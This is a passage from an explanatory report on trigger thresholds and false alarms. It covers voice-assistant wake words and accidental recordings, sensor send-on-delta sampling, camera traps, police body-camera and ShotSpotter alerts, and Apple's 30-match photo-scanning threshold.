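| Gruenstein and colleagues, Google, 2017 (lenient first stage) | 0.02 | 3.5% |
| Nayak and colleagues, Apple, 2022 | 0.01 | 2.4% |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, Meta, 2023 | 0.1 | 4.7% |
| Kim and colleagues, 2026 (full model) | 0.47 | 4.5% |
| Kim and colleagues, 2026 (compressed model) | 0.26 | 6.7% |

These figures are only loosely comparable because they come from different phrases and test recordings. The 2026 detector looks worse than the older ones, but it needed no training for its wake word. It uses an existing speech recognizer, averages the recognizer's internal representation of 40 recordings of the phrase, and measures how closely new sound resembles that average. Meta's detectors were trained on up to 235,000 recordings of the phrase. The new method could make it much easier to add a wake word, but even the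 compressed model has 12.7 million parameters, about a thousand times as many as fit into Google's 13 kilobytes. It would be too large for the always-on stage of a phone like the one Google designed for.

The last two rows also show that a threshold doesn't transfer exactly to new recordings. The researchers chose both thresholds on separate validation recordings with the same limit of 0.5 false alarms an hour. The compressed model ended up well below that limit, so its higher miss rate may be partly due to a threshold that was stricter than necessary.

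The best detection threshold depends on the product. *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference*, a 2025 paper on a small wearable device, describes a threshold chosen to keep false alarms rare, because a user can repeat a missed word while a false alarm drains the battery. An assistant that rechecks detections on a server can use a lower threshold on the device.

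### Doing without a wake word

Some developers want to drop the wake word so people can talk to a device as they would to someone in the room. The trigger then has to detect whether the speaker is addressing the device, which is much harder than recognizing a fixed phrase. "Turn that on" can sound the same whether the speaker means it for a device or for another person.

*Selective Attention System (SAS)* (Kim, Anjum and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gate from the company Attention Labs. The gate first uses the direction of the sound to suppress sources such as a television. A small classifier then scores each utterance, and a third stage adjusts the decision based on the recent conversation. The gate runs on the device, before any transcription, and passes the audio on only if its confidence is high enough.

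On 60 hours of English conversation among several speakers, the audio-only version caught 83% of the speech meant for the device, and 89% of what it passed on was correct. With a camera, the figures rose to 93% and 97%. The conversation history mattered most, and removing it from the camera version cut the F1 score from 0.95 to 0.57. The company ran this evaluation on its own data and deliberately included many ambiguous utterances, so history may matter less in ordinary use. About one in nine of the audio-only version's activations was a mistake, a share that would probably be higher in a home where people mostly talk to each other.

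### Unequal error rates between speakers

An average miss rate can hide large differences between people. The clearest evidence comes from a study of dysarthria, a disorder that affects control of the muscles used in speech. In *Enhancing Voice Wake-Up for Dysarthria*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a Mandarin detector on typical speech. It missed 37% of the wake words from speakers with dysarthria and none from speakers without it. It also fired wrongly on 16% of the dysarthric speakers' other phrases, compared with 1.5% for the control group, so lowering the threshold to catch more of their wake words would have raised an already high false-alarm rate.

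Training on speech from other people with dysarthria reduced the miss rate to 19%, and adding three minutes of each user's own speech reduced it to 8%. Detection was still poor for the person with the least intelligible speech. The test had only six dysarthric speakers and two controls, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

*Optimizing Dysarthria Wake-Up Word Spotting* (2024) reports that one entry in a 2024 competition on wake-word detection for people with dysarthria missed just 0.5% of wake words. The competition used short recordings made without background noise, and the systems didn't have to monitor continuous sound, as *PB-LRDWWS System for the SLT 2024 Low-Resource Dysarthria Wake-Up Word Spotting Challenge* (2024) explains. The result shows that recordings of a user's own voice can help a great deal, but detection is harder in a kitchen, where a device has to listen continuously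 and through background noise.

Differences by age and accent are smaller. In *Personalizing Keyword Spotting with Speaker Information*, Labrador, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested a Google detector for "Okay Google" and "Hey Google". Its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent, was 1.9% overall and 3.6% for children under 12. By country, it was 3.7% for the United States, 3.3% for India, 0.8% for Australia and 0.6% for Britain. Accent alone probably doesn't explain this pattern, since American English did worst. The recordings from some countries may have been harder.

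Giving the detector a signature of the user's voice lowered the error rate for Indian children from 3.7% to 2.8% but barely changed the overall rate. The detector also came to depend on that signature. For users who had skipped the voice setup, the error rate rose to 40%, until the researchers retrained the model to work without one.

In *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me*, López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues (2026) looked for performance gaps between groups of speakers in a Spanish detector from Telefónica. The F1 scores were 0.986 for men and 0.983 for women, and ranged from 0.978 to 0.987 across accents. The largest gap was between speakers aged 21 to 30 (0.996) and those aged 41 to 50 (0.983). In a group with 115 test clips, about three errors would produce a difference of that size. The test had nobody under 21 and too few people over 50 to assess, so it left out the ages at which problems seem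 most likely.

The researchers then hid random frequency bands during training to make the detector rely less on the features of particular voices. They report that this reduced the age gap by 84% and the accent gap by 40%, but the scores in their tables imply reductions of about 60% and 3%. The age gap shrank almost entirely because the youngest group's score fell, while older speakers gained almost nothing.

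After detecting the wake word, a voice assistant may still mistranscribe the command that follows. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) reports that transcription was significantly less accurate for older adults with dementia than for other older adults, especially for commands such as asking Alexa to turn on the bedroom lights.

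## Accidental recordings by voice assistants

Most of the error rates in the previous section come from companies that tested their own detectors on their own recordings. In 2019 and 2020, two academic teams tested finished products instead. They played hundreds of hours of speech to smart speakers and counted how often a speaker activated when nobody had said its wake word.

### Playing television to smart speakers

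In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) at Northeastern University and Imperial College London tested seven speakers: a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod, four Amazon Echo Dots from two generations, and a Harman Kardon Invoke, which ran Microsoft's assistant Cortana. They put the speakers in an insulated cabinet and played them 134 hours of dialogue from 12 Netflix series, just over a million words. They played all of it twice in the United States and twice in Britain, 536 hours in total. A camera recorded when each speaker's light came on, and the researchers ignored activations when the subtitles around that moment contained the wake word.

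In the American tests, the Invoke had 54 distinct false alarms, an older Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo" had 53, and the HomePod had 51. A scene that set off the same speaker in both rounds counts only once, so the Invoke's rate was between 0.2 and 0.4 false alarms per hour. That is two to four times the 0.1 per hour that usually satisfied people in the user research Meta cites. The study's most prominent figure, 0.95 per hour, is the older Echo Dot's rate during one series, *Riverdale*, not an average.

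The median duration of the false alarms was at most 4 or 5 seconds (the paper gives both figures), but a tenth of the HomePod's lasted 10 seconds or more. At the dialogue's average pace, 10 seconds is about 22 words, enough for a diagnosis or a name and address.

The team then replayed the scenes that had set off a speaker, in most cases ten more times. Most false alarms occurred in less than a quarter of the runs. Even on the Google Home Mini, the most consistent speaker, only 21% of false alarms occurred in more than three-quarters of the runs. Owners therefore can't easily learn which phrases to avoid.

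Dubois and colleagues also checked whether the speakers were recording in secret. Amazon and Google let users see a log of activations, and these logs matched the camera footage almost perfectly. Four activations seen on camera were missing from the logs, and for three of them the speaker appeared, based on its network traffic, to have sent audio. The researchers found no evidence of deliberate false activations or hidden wake words.

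### A second test with more speakers

In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) tested 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers. They taped light sensors over the indicator lights and placed the speakers about a meter from a loudspeaker in a soundproof chamber. They used 13 English sources, including sitcoms, newscasts, audiobooks and recorded dinner parties, and played 24 hours of each twice. When a smart speaker lit up, they replayed that snippet ten times to confirm it could set off the speaker again. Two reviewers then removed cases where someone had actually said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa".

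| Wake word | Confirmed false alarms in 312 hours of audio | Hours of audio per false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 | 1.6 |
| Alexa | 100 | 3.1 |
| Computer (Amazon) | 80 | 3.9 |
| Amazon | 67 | 4.7 |
| Echo (Amazon) | 43 | 7.3 |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 23 | 14 |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 35 |

At these rates, a television on for six hours a day near an Alexa speaker would trigger it by mistake once or twice a day. Six hours of noise without speech or music triggered none of the speakers, although a car horn in *The Simpsons* did trigger "Alexa".

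The two studies disagree about which products are worst. The HomePod was among the worst in the first study and the best in the second. "Echo" did worse than Amazon's other wake words in the first study, which used an older Echo Dot, but better than them in the second, which used a newer one. The counting method probably explains part of the difference, since Schönherr and colleagues left out false alarms they couldn't repeat, and the HomePod's were harder to repeat than Amazon's or Google's. But it can't explain all of it, because about nine of the HomePod's 51 false alarms in the first study were highly repeatable, and the second study found only that many in total, in more than twice as much audio. Different software versions or acoustics may explain the rest. I would put little weight on either ranking.

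The counting rule also affects how repeatable false alarms appear to be. About 75% of the confirmed false alarms on Amazon and Google speakers recurred in at least four of the ten replays, a much higher share than in the first study.

The 2020 paper describes a published collection of more than 1,000 verified phrases, but the journal version, *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers* (2022), describes one of more than 350, so the smaller number is safer to cite.

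Nobody seems to have published a repeat of either experiment between 2024 and 2026. The recent evidence comes from logs of assistants in use, and it shows that false alarms still happen. In the Samsung study from the previous section, 36% of the labeled interactions were unintended. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026) examines utterances that a mobile assistant couldn't match to anything it can do. After duplicates were removed, 71% of the labeled utterances were unintended, and many were long fragments of background speech. Neither percentage accounts for how many hours the assistants spent listening, so an hourly rate of false alarms can't be calculated from either.

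### Why ordinary speech sets off the trigger

Many of the phrases sound like the wake word. Schönherr and colleagues list "unacceptable" and "election" for "Alexa", "a city" for "Hey Siri", and "tobacco" for "Echo". To find such phrases systematically, they measured how far the sounds of a word are from the sounds of the wake word:

distance = (s × S + d × D + i × I) / N

S is the number of speech sounds that differ, D the number missing, I the number of extra sounds, and N the total number of sounds. The weights s, d and i set how much each kind of difference matters. The researchers had computer voices read 50,000 English words to the speakers and looked for the weights that best predicted which words would trigger them. These were 1.46 for a wrong sound, 1.30 for a missing one and only 0.24 for an extra one. The detectors apparently tolerate extra sounds as long as most of the right ones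 are there.

A refined version, which also accounts for how similar two sounds are, predicted accidental triggers fairly well for some wake words. Of the 100 words closest to "Computer", 32 set off the speaker. A company could run this kind of test before choosing a wake word, but would need to repeat it for each language. For example, the Chinese word for "big brother", *dàgē*, often sets off speakers that use the wake word "Echo".

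Tests with these computer voices may overstate how often people cause false alarms. For *Effects of Prosodic Variations on Accidental Triggers of a commercial Voice Assistant*, Siegert (2021) collected 5,251 recordings of 76 people saying phrases that had set off Amazon's speakers in the Bochum tests. Only 150 of the recordings (2.9%) set off an Echo Dot, though 54 of the 76 people set it off at least once. Recordings with more variation in pitch were more likely to set it off, but speaking speed made no clear difference. Most of the speakers weren't native English speakers, and they said the phrases in isolation, so the percentage could differ in normal conversation.

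Other false alarms have no obvious explanation. Dubois and colleagues often couldn't hear any resemblance to the wake word and couldn't reproduce the false alarm by saying the line themselves. The risk seemed higher with unclear speech, including mumbling, heavy accents, singing, and the Spanish dialogue in *Narcos*. The detectors also ignored most real uses of the wake word "computer", which appeared 60 times in the subtitles but set off a speaker only 12 times. The researchers suspect that the manufacturers try to make the detectors ignore wake words spoken out of context.

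Schönherr and colleagues gained full access to the software of a first-generation Echo and found that its trigger fires when the score exceeds 0.57. The threshold drops to 0.43 while the device is playing music or in a call. The lower threshold presumably helps the owner interrupt a loud song, but it should also cause more false alarms.

### The second check comes after the upload

Amazon's servers can recheck the wake word only after an Echo has started sending them audio. Schönherr and colleagues found that the servers take one or two seconds to reject a false wake word, and by then they have received at least that much speech. If the servers also accept the false wake word, the upload can easily last 10 seconds or more.

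The servers also accepted about half of the false alarms, though the share varied by wake word. Microsoft's servers accepted only 8 of the nearly 200 false alarms from Cortana, so the Cortana speaker produced few long recordings even though it had the most false alarms.

Suppose a rejected false alarm uploads 1.5 seconds of sound and an accepted one uploads 10. Without a server check that can stop the upload, 100 false alarms would send 1,000 seconds. If the servers reject half of them, the total is 50 × 1.5 + 50 × 10 = 575 seconds. If they reject 96, as Microsoft's would, the total is 184 seconds. A loose trigger on the device can therefore expose less speech than a stricter one if the server check is good enough. But it uploads people's speech more often, and a clip of a second or two can contain a name.

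### What happened to the recordings

Accidental recordings became a public issue in 2019, when journalists reported that people were listening to them. Schönherr and colleagues cite reports by Bloomberg about Amazon workers, by the Belgian broadcaster VRT about Google, and by the *Guardian* about Apple contractors who regularly heard confidential details. The companies had reviewers transcribe and label recordings, which helps improve speech recognition. After the reports, many companies paused these programs.

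The reports appeared around the time that users began suing Apple and Google. Both companies eventually settled, and neither admitted wrongdoing.

The Siri lawsuit began in August 2019. According to Courthouse News' *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case* (2025), the plaintiffs said that Siri had recorded them when they had neither said "Hey Siri" nor pressed a button, and that Apple had disclosed conversations to contractors or shared data with advertisers. Apple agreed to pay $95 million under the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), which covers American owners of Siri devices whose private conversations Apple obtained through an unintended activation between September 17, 2014 and the end of 2024. Claimants had to confirm under oath that this had happened to them, and could receive up to $20 per device for at most five devices.

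Judge Jeffrey White approved the settlement on September 4, 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Apple's $95 Million Deal Over Siri Recordings Gets Final Nod* (2025) reports, and signed an amended order on September 22. An appeal delayed the payments. Claim Depot's *Apple Siri $95 Million Privacy Class Action Settlement* reports that the appeal ended in November 2025 and puts the payment date at about January 23, 2026.

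The Google lawsuit began in July 2019 and took even longer. *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2026), filed by the parties in January 2026, sets the amount at $68 million. Some users objected both to the recordings and to receiving advertisements after false alarms, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). The plaintiffs also claimed that devices could activate by design, either to collect data for improving speech recognition or in response to sounds such as breaking glass, according to Rijo's *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (2026).

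Judge Beth Labson Freeman gave the settlement final approval on October 13, 2026. About 1.49 million people had filed claims. Rijo reports that buyers of Google devices should get roughly $18 to $56 each, and people in the privacy group, whose conversations the assistant recorded by mistake, about $2 to $10. The buyers had a stronger legal position because the court had allowed them to sue as a class for breach of contract but refused to certify a class of users with accidental recordings.

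Because both cases ended in settlements, no court decided whether accidental recording broke the law. The settlement amounts are also weak evidence of how often it happened. Apple's payment depends on the number of devices, whether each made one accidental recording or a hundred.

### Fewer errors or less harm per error

The total harm from accidental recordings is roughly the number of false alarms multiplied by the average harm from each. A company can reduce either, and most remedies since 2019 have reduced the average harm.

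A few remedies reduce the number of false alarms. In April 2020, Google introduced a setting that lets users make the wake-word detector less sensitive, though they may have to repeat themselves more often. Schönherr and colleagues recommend two-word wake phrases, which take users almost no extra effort. Their results mostly support this, since "OK Google" and "Hey Siri" had the fewest false alarms of the English wake words.

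Dubois and colleagues suggest moving the second check onto the device. This would leave the first detector's error rate unchanged, but fewer of its false alarms would send audio off the device. Schönherr and colleagues go further and propose that the speaker transcribe the sound locally. If the transcript looked like a command, the speaker would upload only the short piece containing the wake word, then send the rest if the servers confirmed the wake word.

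The Samsung check that Saraswat and colleagues tested also runs on the device, but too late to prevent the recording. It prevents unwanted replies and actions, which could make accidental recordings harder to notice, because an unexpected reply is one of the clearest signs that an assistant was listening.

Processing requests on the device makes each false alarm less harmful because the recording doesn't have to leave the home, although the trigger still fires just as often. In March 2025, Amazon withdrew a setting that had let some American Echo owners have their requests processed without sending the recordings to its servers. The company said that its new generative AI features needed the computing power of the cloud. The change shouldn't have affected how often those speakers had false alarms, but each false alarm could again send audio to Amazon.

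With opt-in review, fewer recordings reach a human listener. Apple's settlement requires the company to publish a web page that further explains how users can opt in. But the owner's choice also affects guests, who may not know there is a speaker in the room. Schönherr and colleagues cite a survey of 116 smart speaker users, who were especially protective of recordings of others, such as guests.

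Deleting a recording limits how long it can do damage, but doesn't help if somebody has already listened to it. Apple agreed to confirm that it had permanently deleted individual Siri recordings from before October 2019. Current users often have to take action to get their recordings deleted. *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices* (2026) reports that Amazon keeps Alexa recordings and transcripts indefinitely unless users delete them or turn on automatic deletion, and that switching off the recording history can take up to 36 hours to take effect. Almost half of the people in the same survey didn't know that the company stored their recordings, and few had ever deleted one. *Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices* (2025) also finds that users are generally confused about when speakers record.

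An indicator light helps only if somebody notices it in time. The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues took apart sent microphone sound only while its light was on. But when the servers reject a false alarm, the upload ends within a second or two, before most people could react. The light is more useful for longer recordings, which an attentive user could interrupt. Xiaomi's was the only one of the 11 speakers that seemed to upload sound with its light off. It appeared to do this for some sounds that its detector had scored just below the threshold, so that the servers could reverse the detector's decision.

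The microphone button prevents all recordings, including intended ones. In another study that Schönherr and colleagues cite, most participants preferred to unplug the speaker, partly because they didn't trust the button and partly because a muted speaker no longer works hands-free. The researchers suggest a privacy mode that the owner could end by saying "Alexa, Alexa, Alexa". Ordinary conversation would very rarely contain anything similar, and the speaker could check for the phrase without contacting a server.

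## Sensors that start cameras, searches or police responses

A wake-word detector has to recognize a phrase, but many sensors use a simpler trigger that only checks whether a measurement has changed. Some of these triggers save a little battery power, while others start cameras or send armed police to a street. A trigger that Apple planned in 2021 would have let its employees look at people's photos.

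### Sending a reading only when it changes

Suppose a thermometer in a cold store takes a reading every minute. It could transmit all 1,440 readings a day, but its battery will last longer if it sends only those that differ enough from the last one it sent. Engineers call this send-on-delta sampling. *On Quasi-Isometry of Threshold-Based Sampling* (2018) defines it formally and lists similar schemes, such as Lebesgue sampling and event-based sampling. If x(t) is the current value and x(t_k) is the last value sent, the sensor transmits again as soon as

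|x(t) − x(t_k)| > δ

The comparison is the trigger, δ is its threshold, and the radio is the gated component.

If the receiver assumes that nothing has changed since the last message, its error never exceeds δ, provided that the sensor checks often enough and no message gets lost. A larger δ saves energy but allows larger errors. Doubling δ halves the number of messages if the temperature rises steadily, but cuts it to about a quarter if the temperature wanders randomly, because a random walk takes about four times as long to get twice as far from its starting point.

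A sensor can transmit even less often if it compares each reading with a prediction, as in *Distributed Event-based State Estimation* (2015). If a cold store warms by the same amount every afternoon, a good prediction includes that rise, and the sensor transmits only when the temperature differs noticeably from the prediction.

Noise makes δ harder to choose. In the simulations in *Edge Triggering in IoT Mesh Networks* (2026), no value of δ worked, because small values let noise trigger transmissions and large ones missed real events. Each transmission also makes a noisy reading the new reference. If δ is three times the standard deviation of the noise and the reference is accurate, only about one reading in 370 triggers a transmission. But that reading then becomes the reference, and at least half of all normal readings differ from it by more than δ, so the sensor soon transmits again. The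 method may still suit a cold store, because engineers designed it for slowly changing quantities such as temperature.

A receiver can also learn from a sensor's silence. *Microgrid Optimal State Estimation Over IoT Wireless Sensor Networks With Event-Based Measurements* (2019) uses the fact that, until the next message arrives, the value must be within δ of the last one sent. This holds only if the sensor is working. A dead thermometer is silent too, so the receiver can't tell a thawing cold store from one at a steady temperature. A common remedy is a heartbeat, a message that the sensor sends at regular intervals whether or not anything has changed. One per hour adds at most 24 messages a day, and the receiver learns of a failure within about an hour. A heartbeat doesn't reveal a thermometer stuck at −18°C if the radio still works.

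### Wildlife cameras

Ecologists use camera traps to record animals. Most have a passive infrared sensor, which triggers the camera when a moving object gives off more or less heat than the background. An animal typically has to be at least 2.7°C warmer than its surroundings to trigger it, according to *An improved camera trap for amphibians, reptiles, small mammals, and large invertebrates*. *Limitations of recreational camera traps for wildlife management and conservation research* says the sensors work best with a difference of more than 5°C. Reptiles and amphibians rarely differ from their surroundings by more than 3°C, so the cameras often miss them. Even mammals can be hard to detect on a hot day.

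To count the animals that the trigger missed, researchers need a second recording. *A comparison of camera trap and permanent recording video camera efficiency* compared six camera traps with continuous video in wildlife underpasses beneath roads. The traps missed 43% of the mammals, even though the researchers had followed published advice on choosing and installing them. In the *Limitations* study, which used time-lapse photos for comparison, the traps missed up to 68% of verified animal activity. The rate varied considerably between cameras, and the researchers couldn't find out why. A difference between two sites could therefore come from the cameras rather than the animals.

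Animals set off many of the triggers that produce empty photos. In the underpasses, 64 of 747 triggers produced photos without an animal. The video showed that an animal had been there in 54 of those cases, which leaves 10 false alarms (1.3% of all triggers). *Empirical evaluation of the spatial scale and detection process* reports 211 empty photos and 1,702 animal detections. Of the empty photos, 120 were taken within five minutes of an animal photo on the same grid of cameras, compared with about 11 expected by chance.

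Camera traps miss some animals because the camera starts too late. When researchers filmed animals in pens for *Optimising Camera Traps for Monitoring Small Mammals*, running stoats often triggered the camera but were gone before it took a picture. Someone who mistook these empty photos for false alarms might make the sensor less sensitive, which would miss even more animals without fixing the delay.

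### Police body cameras

Body cameras can capture what happened before a trigger by keeping a buffer of recent footage, much longer than a smart speaker's buffer. Police Chief Magazine's *The Evolution of Body-Worn Camera Technology Brings Policy-Based Automatic Recording* describes a holster sensor that starts the camera when an officer draws a gun and saves the previous two minutes. Other triggers include switching on a vehicle's emergency lights, exceeding a set speed, and entering an area the department has marked on a map.

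These triggers exist because officers don't always switch their cameras on. White, Malm and Katz (2024) call this a continuing concern. They found that whether officers activated their cameras did not depend mainly on the officers' characteristics or performance, so a department probably can't solve the problem just by identifying a few careless officers.

Although this gate is default-off, a miss is often worse than a false alarm. An unwanted recording can invade someone's privacy, but a department can restrict access to it or delete it, whereas nobody can recreate missing footage of a shooting. It therefore makes sense for triggers to fire readily. Versaterm, which sells such triggers, acknowledges in *Navigating Manual vs. Automatic Activation in Police Camera Use* that one meant to capture foot chases can also fire when an officer goes jogging. It says that these recordings take up storage,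 give supervisors more to review and can erode trust in the system.

Nobody seems to have published an independent measurement of how often these triggers fail. The testing center CJTTEC reviewed products that detect when an officer draws, points or fires a gun, at the request of the US National Institute of Justice, but the review was a survey of the available technology. Axon, which makes body cameras, advertises that its automatic signals can account for 30% or more of monthly activations, but doesn't explain how it calculated that figure.

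Even if the 30% is accurate, it isn't an error rate, because some officers would have pressed the button themselves a moment later and the figure leaves out the times a trigger failed to fire. A department could estimate the miss rate by checking its reports of drawn guns to see whether the holster sensor started a recording each time. To find out how much footage the sensor adds, the department would also need to know how often the officer had already started the camera.

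### Gunshot detectors that send police

ShotSpotter uses microphones, software and human reviewers to detect gunfire and alert the police. The software first flags sounds that resemble gunshots and calculates where they came from. An employee of the manufacturer, now called SoundThinking, then listens to the audio and decides whether to send an alert, ideally within a minute. Reviewers dismiss most of the sounds, but officers responding to an alert may arrive expecting a gunman. In Chicago, police gave the alerts the same priority as a gun crime in progress.

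The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them and evidence of a gun crime for 4,556, which is 9.1% of all alerts and 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. Officers documented stopping someone after 1,056 alerts. They patted someone down in 825 of these cases and recovered a gun in 152.

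The alerts also affected how officers treated people at other times. The inspector general's staff read a sample of 72 further stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter, and in ten of them the officers cited how often alerts occurred in the area. One officer cited the many nearby alerts as a reason to suspect that a heavy object in a man's pocket was a gun, but a pat-down found no weapon. A false alarm can therefore do harm long after the police have left, by making a neighborhood look more dangerous than it is.

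The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, found that of 940 gunshot alerts in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 as shootings (13%) and judged 47 unfounded (5%), for example because the sound came from firecrackers. They couldn't confirm the other 771 either way. Officers spent about 427 hours on the unfounded and unconfirmed alerts. Across the eight months the auditors sampled, the confirmed share ranged from 8% to 20%.

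ShotSpotter nevertheless usually met the 90% performance target in its New York contract, which uses this formula:

alerts / (alerts + undetected shootings + shootings dismissed as other sounds)

False alarms count as alerts, so they raise ShotSpotter's score. In February 2022, its worst month of that year in Manhattan, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts and missed 30 shootings, which gave it a score of 78%. Another 165 false alarms would have raised the score to 90%.

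The formula also counts every alert, whether or not police confirm it, but counts misses only when police know there was a shooting. If 20% of those 105 alerts were confirmed shootings, the highest share in any sampled month, ShotSpotter would have reported only 21 of 51 confirmed shootings, or 41%. This is a rough estimate because the 20% comes from a different month and covers the whole city, but it shows that the contract score can be far from a detection rate.

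### Why missing evidence doesn't prove a false alarm

Neither audit established how many alerts were false. In SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, the company argues that police often find nothing after real gunfire because the shooter has picked up the casings, the witnesses have left or the officers have little time to search. This is a reasonable objection. Ignoring the cases where police happen to find an unrelated gun, the share of alerts with evidence is

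share that are real gunfire × chance that police find evidence of real gunfire

Chicago's 10.9% is compatible with very different values for the two factors.

| Chance that police find evidence of real gunfire | Share of alerts that are real | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11% | 89% |
| 50% | 22% | 78% |
| 25% | 44% | 56% |
| 11% | 99% | 1% |

SoundThinking claims a false positive rate of 0.5%. If that means 0.5% of alerts are false, Chicago's police must have found evidence after only about 11% of real shootings. That is possible, but the company's figure is weak evidence for it. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022*, which SoundThinking commissioned, confirmed an overall accuracy of 97.69%. But the company finds errors by investigating clients' reports of suspected mistakes. Officers who find an empty street usually can't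 tell whether anybody fired a gun, and errors they don't report aren't counted. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) object that customer reports can't replace rigorous testing. In New York, officers judged alerts unfounded at ten times the rate that the company claims, and some of the unconfirmed alerts were probably false too.

Some critics wrongly treat unconfirmed ShotSpotter alerts as known false alarms. When the New York audit came out, Comptroller Brad Lander spoke of police chasing "car backfires and construction noise", according to Security Management's *NYPD Officers Responding Unconfirmed Gunshots*, but the audit didn't show what had caused the unconfirmed alerts. Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*, by a researcher who wrote a large evaluation of the system, more cautiously calls misclassified noise one possible explanation for unfounded alerts.

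In signal detection theory, the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless bangs, such as fireworks and backfires, that lead to an alert. Calculating it requires knowing how many of these bangs the system ignored. A city could measure it by setting off fireworks and safely firing guns at recorded times, without telling the company's reviewers. To work out how many alerts were false, the city would also need the base rate of real gunfire.

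SoundThinking (2024) answered the New York audit with a letter arguing that the system's main value is telling police about gunfire in real time. The audit partly supports this. Nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings, and officers arrived 1 minute 38 seconds faster for ShotSpotter alerts than for outdoor shootings reported by phone.

Every dispatch takes officers away from other work. In *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times*, Topper and Ferrazares (2023) counted about 70 ShotSpotter dispatches a day in Chicago and argue that these dispatches slowed responses to 911 emergencies. According to Vital City, they found delays of one minute for dispatch and nearly two for arrival. Both false alarms and correct alerts about shooters who have already left contribute to the delays, because both occupy officers.

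Chicago switched off its gunshot sensors in September 2024. According to UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*, response times for the most urgent emergencies then fell by an average of 4.2 minutes in areas where the sensors had been. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* replies that the analysis has no published method and doesn't account for seasonal changes. If that is right, the faster responses can't be confidently attributed to the shutdown.

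Cities are still divided over gunshot detection. In June 2026, Detroit's council narrowly voted to keep ShotSpotter, as Kinchen (2026) reports in *Detroit City Council extends contract with controversial ShotSpotter program*. Chicago has been revising its plan to test gunshot detection again, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* (2026).

### Apple's 30-match threshold

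In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos people upload to iCloud. A false alarm could have led Apple's employees to look at someone's private photos, and a mistake by those employees could have caused a false report of a serious crime. Apple therefore designed the trigger to fire only after many matches.

*Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) describes how Apple planned to detect known child abuse images in uploaded photos. The phone would compute a perceptual hash of each photo, a code designed to stay the same when somebody resizes or crops the picture. It would compare this code with an encrypted list of codes for known abuse images and attach the encrypted result to the upload. The phone couldn't read the result, and Apple's servers could decrypt the matches only once an account had passed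 a threshold, initially 30 matches. The servers would then recheck the matching pictures with a different hash. If they matched again, an employee would look at low-resolution copies before Apple disabled the account and reported the user to a child safety organization.

In Apple's test, 3 of 100 million ordinary photos matched by mistake. To be cautious, the company assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times as high. Suppose an account has n photos, each with a probability p of a false match, and write λ for the expected number of false matches, n × p. If the errors are independent and λ is small, the chance of at least m false matches is about

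λ^m / m!

With 10,000 photos, λ is 0.01. Among a million accounts of that size, about 10,000 would have at least one false match, but only about 50 would have two or more, and probably none would have three. An account could hold 5.7 million photos and still have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching a threshold of 30 by accident. Apple's target was one in a trillion, and the company says it chose 30 by assuming every library was larger than the largest one that existed.

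The calculation depends on independence between photos, which Apple's document doesn't mention. People often take many nearly identical pictures, and a perceptual hash tends to give them the same code. In an extreme case, 10,000 photos might consist of 333 bursts of 30, with every picture in a burst getting the same code. One falsely matched burst would then be enough to reach the threshold, and the chance of that is 333 in a million, or about 1 in 3,000. Counting near-duplicates as a single match would avoid this problem.

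An attacker could also create false matches by altering harmless pictures and getting them into someone's library. Apple included the second hash to guard against this. Even if the pictures matched on both hashes, a reviewer should see that they were harmless.

The high threshold would also have caused misses, since someone with 20 known abuse images would never have reached human review. The system couldn't detect new images either, because it only looked for copies of known ones.

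Most of the criticism was about deliberate misuse, not accidental matches. Security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that governments could use the system for mass surveillance, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). A government might demand that Apple add political images to the list. Apple replied that it would refuse such requests, that the list would contain only entries submitted by child safety organizations in at least two jurisdictions, and that its reviewers would report only abuse images. These safeguards would make secret misuse harder, but they depend partly on Apple being able to keep refusing. A threshold of 30 matches doesn't protect against this kind of misuse, because someone with 30 banned political images would reach it through correct matches.

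Apple had chosen to check only uploads, but the blog Educated Guesswork pointed out that nothing in the system prevented the company from scanning photos that never left the phone. For accounts below the threshold, Apple planned to have phones add fake matches so that its servers couldn't count the real ones. Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI (ftPSI-AD)* objected that nobody had quantified how much uncertainty this would create.

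Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. By 2023, the company had largely accepted its critics' argument. It wrote to a child safety group that year that scanning privately stored photos would give data thieves new ways to attack and could lead to broader surveillance.

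## Calling a larger model only when a small one is unsure

Apple's plan used a threshold to protect people's privacy, but many AI products use one just to save money. They have a small language model handle most requests and run a larger one only when the small one seems likely to get the answer wrong.

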